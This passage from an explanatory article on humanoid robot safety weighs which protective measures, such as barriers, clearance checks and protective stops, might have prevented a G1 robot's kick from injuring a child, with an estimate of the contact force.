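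| Barrier around the stage | Very probably, if small children couldn't get under it | Whether the organisers put one up |
| Check for clear space before each kick | Probably, with nobody within 2.4 m | Whether the robot had any means of detecting people |
| Protective stop during the kick | Doubtful, because the robot was probably on one leg and might have fallen on him | Whether an operator had a stop button |
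| Slower or lighter kick | It would have reduced the harm | The actual force |
| Learned judgement about children | Only if it could cancel a programmed routine | Whether any learned component was active |

Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 N, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. That figure may be too low for a fast kick. The contact formula from the section on protective functions gives about 390 N when a foot with an effective mass of 2 kg hits a child's abdomen at 3 m/s, if the child has an effective mass of 10 kg and the abdomen has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. These values are assumptions, and only a measurement could establish the actual force.

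Lim also reports that a G1 injured a child at a festival in March by swinging its arm during a dance. A better detector might have helped in both cases, but the missing layer was probably distance, which is by far the cheapest to add. Someone also has to be responsible for maintaining that distance. If the maker relies on the organiser to keep the crowd back, and the organiser relies on the robot to stop for children, neither protection is in place.

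The best remedy is a barrier that a child can't get through, combined with software that prevents the robot from starting a kick unless the space is clear. The software has to finish its check before the robot lifts its foot, so it can't protect a child who runs in faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s. The barrier would stop that child, but it is practical only for a show, because a robot that does housework has to move around the same rooms as the children who live there.
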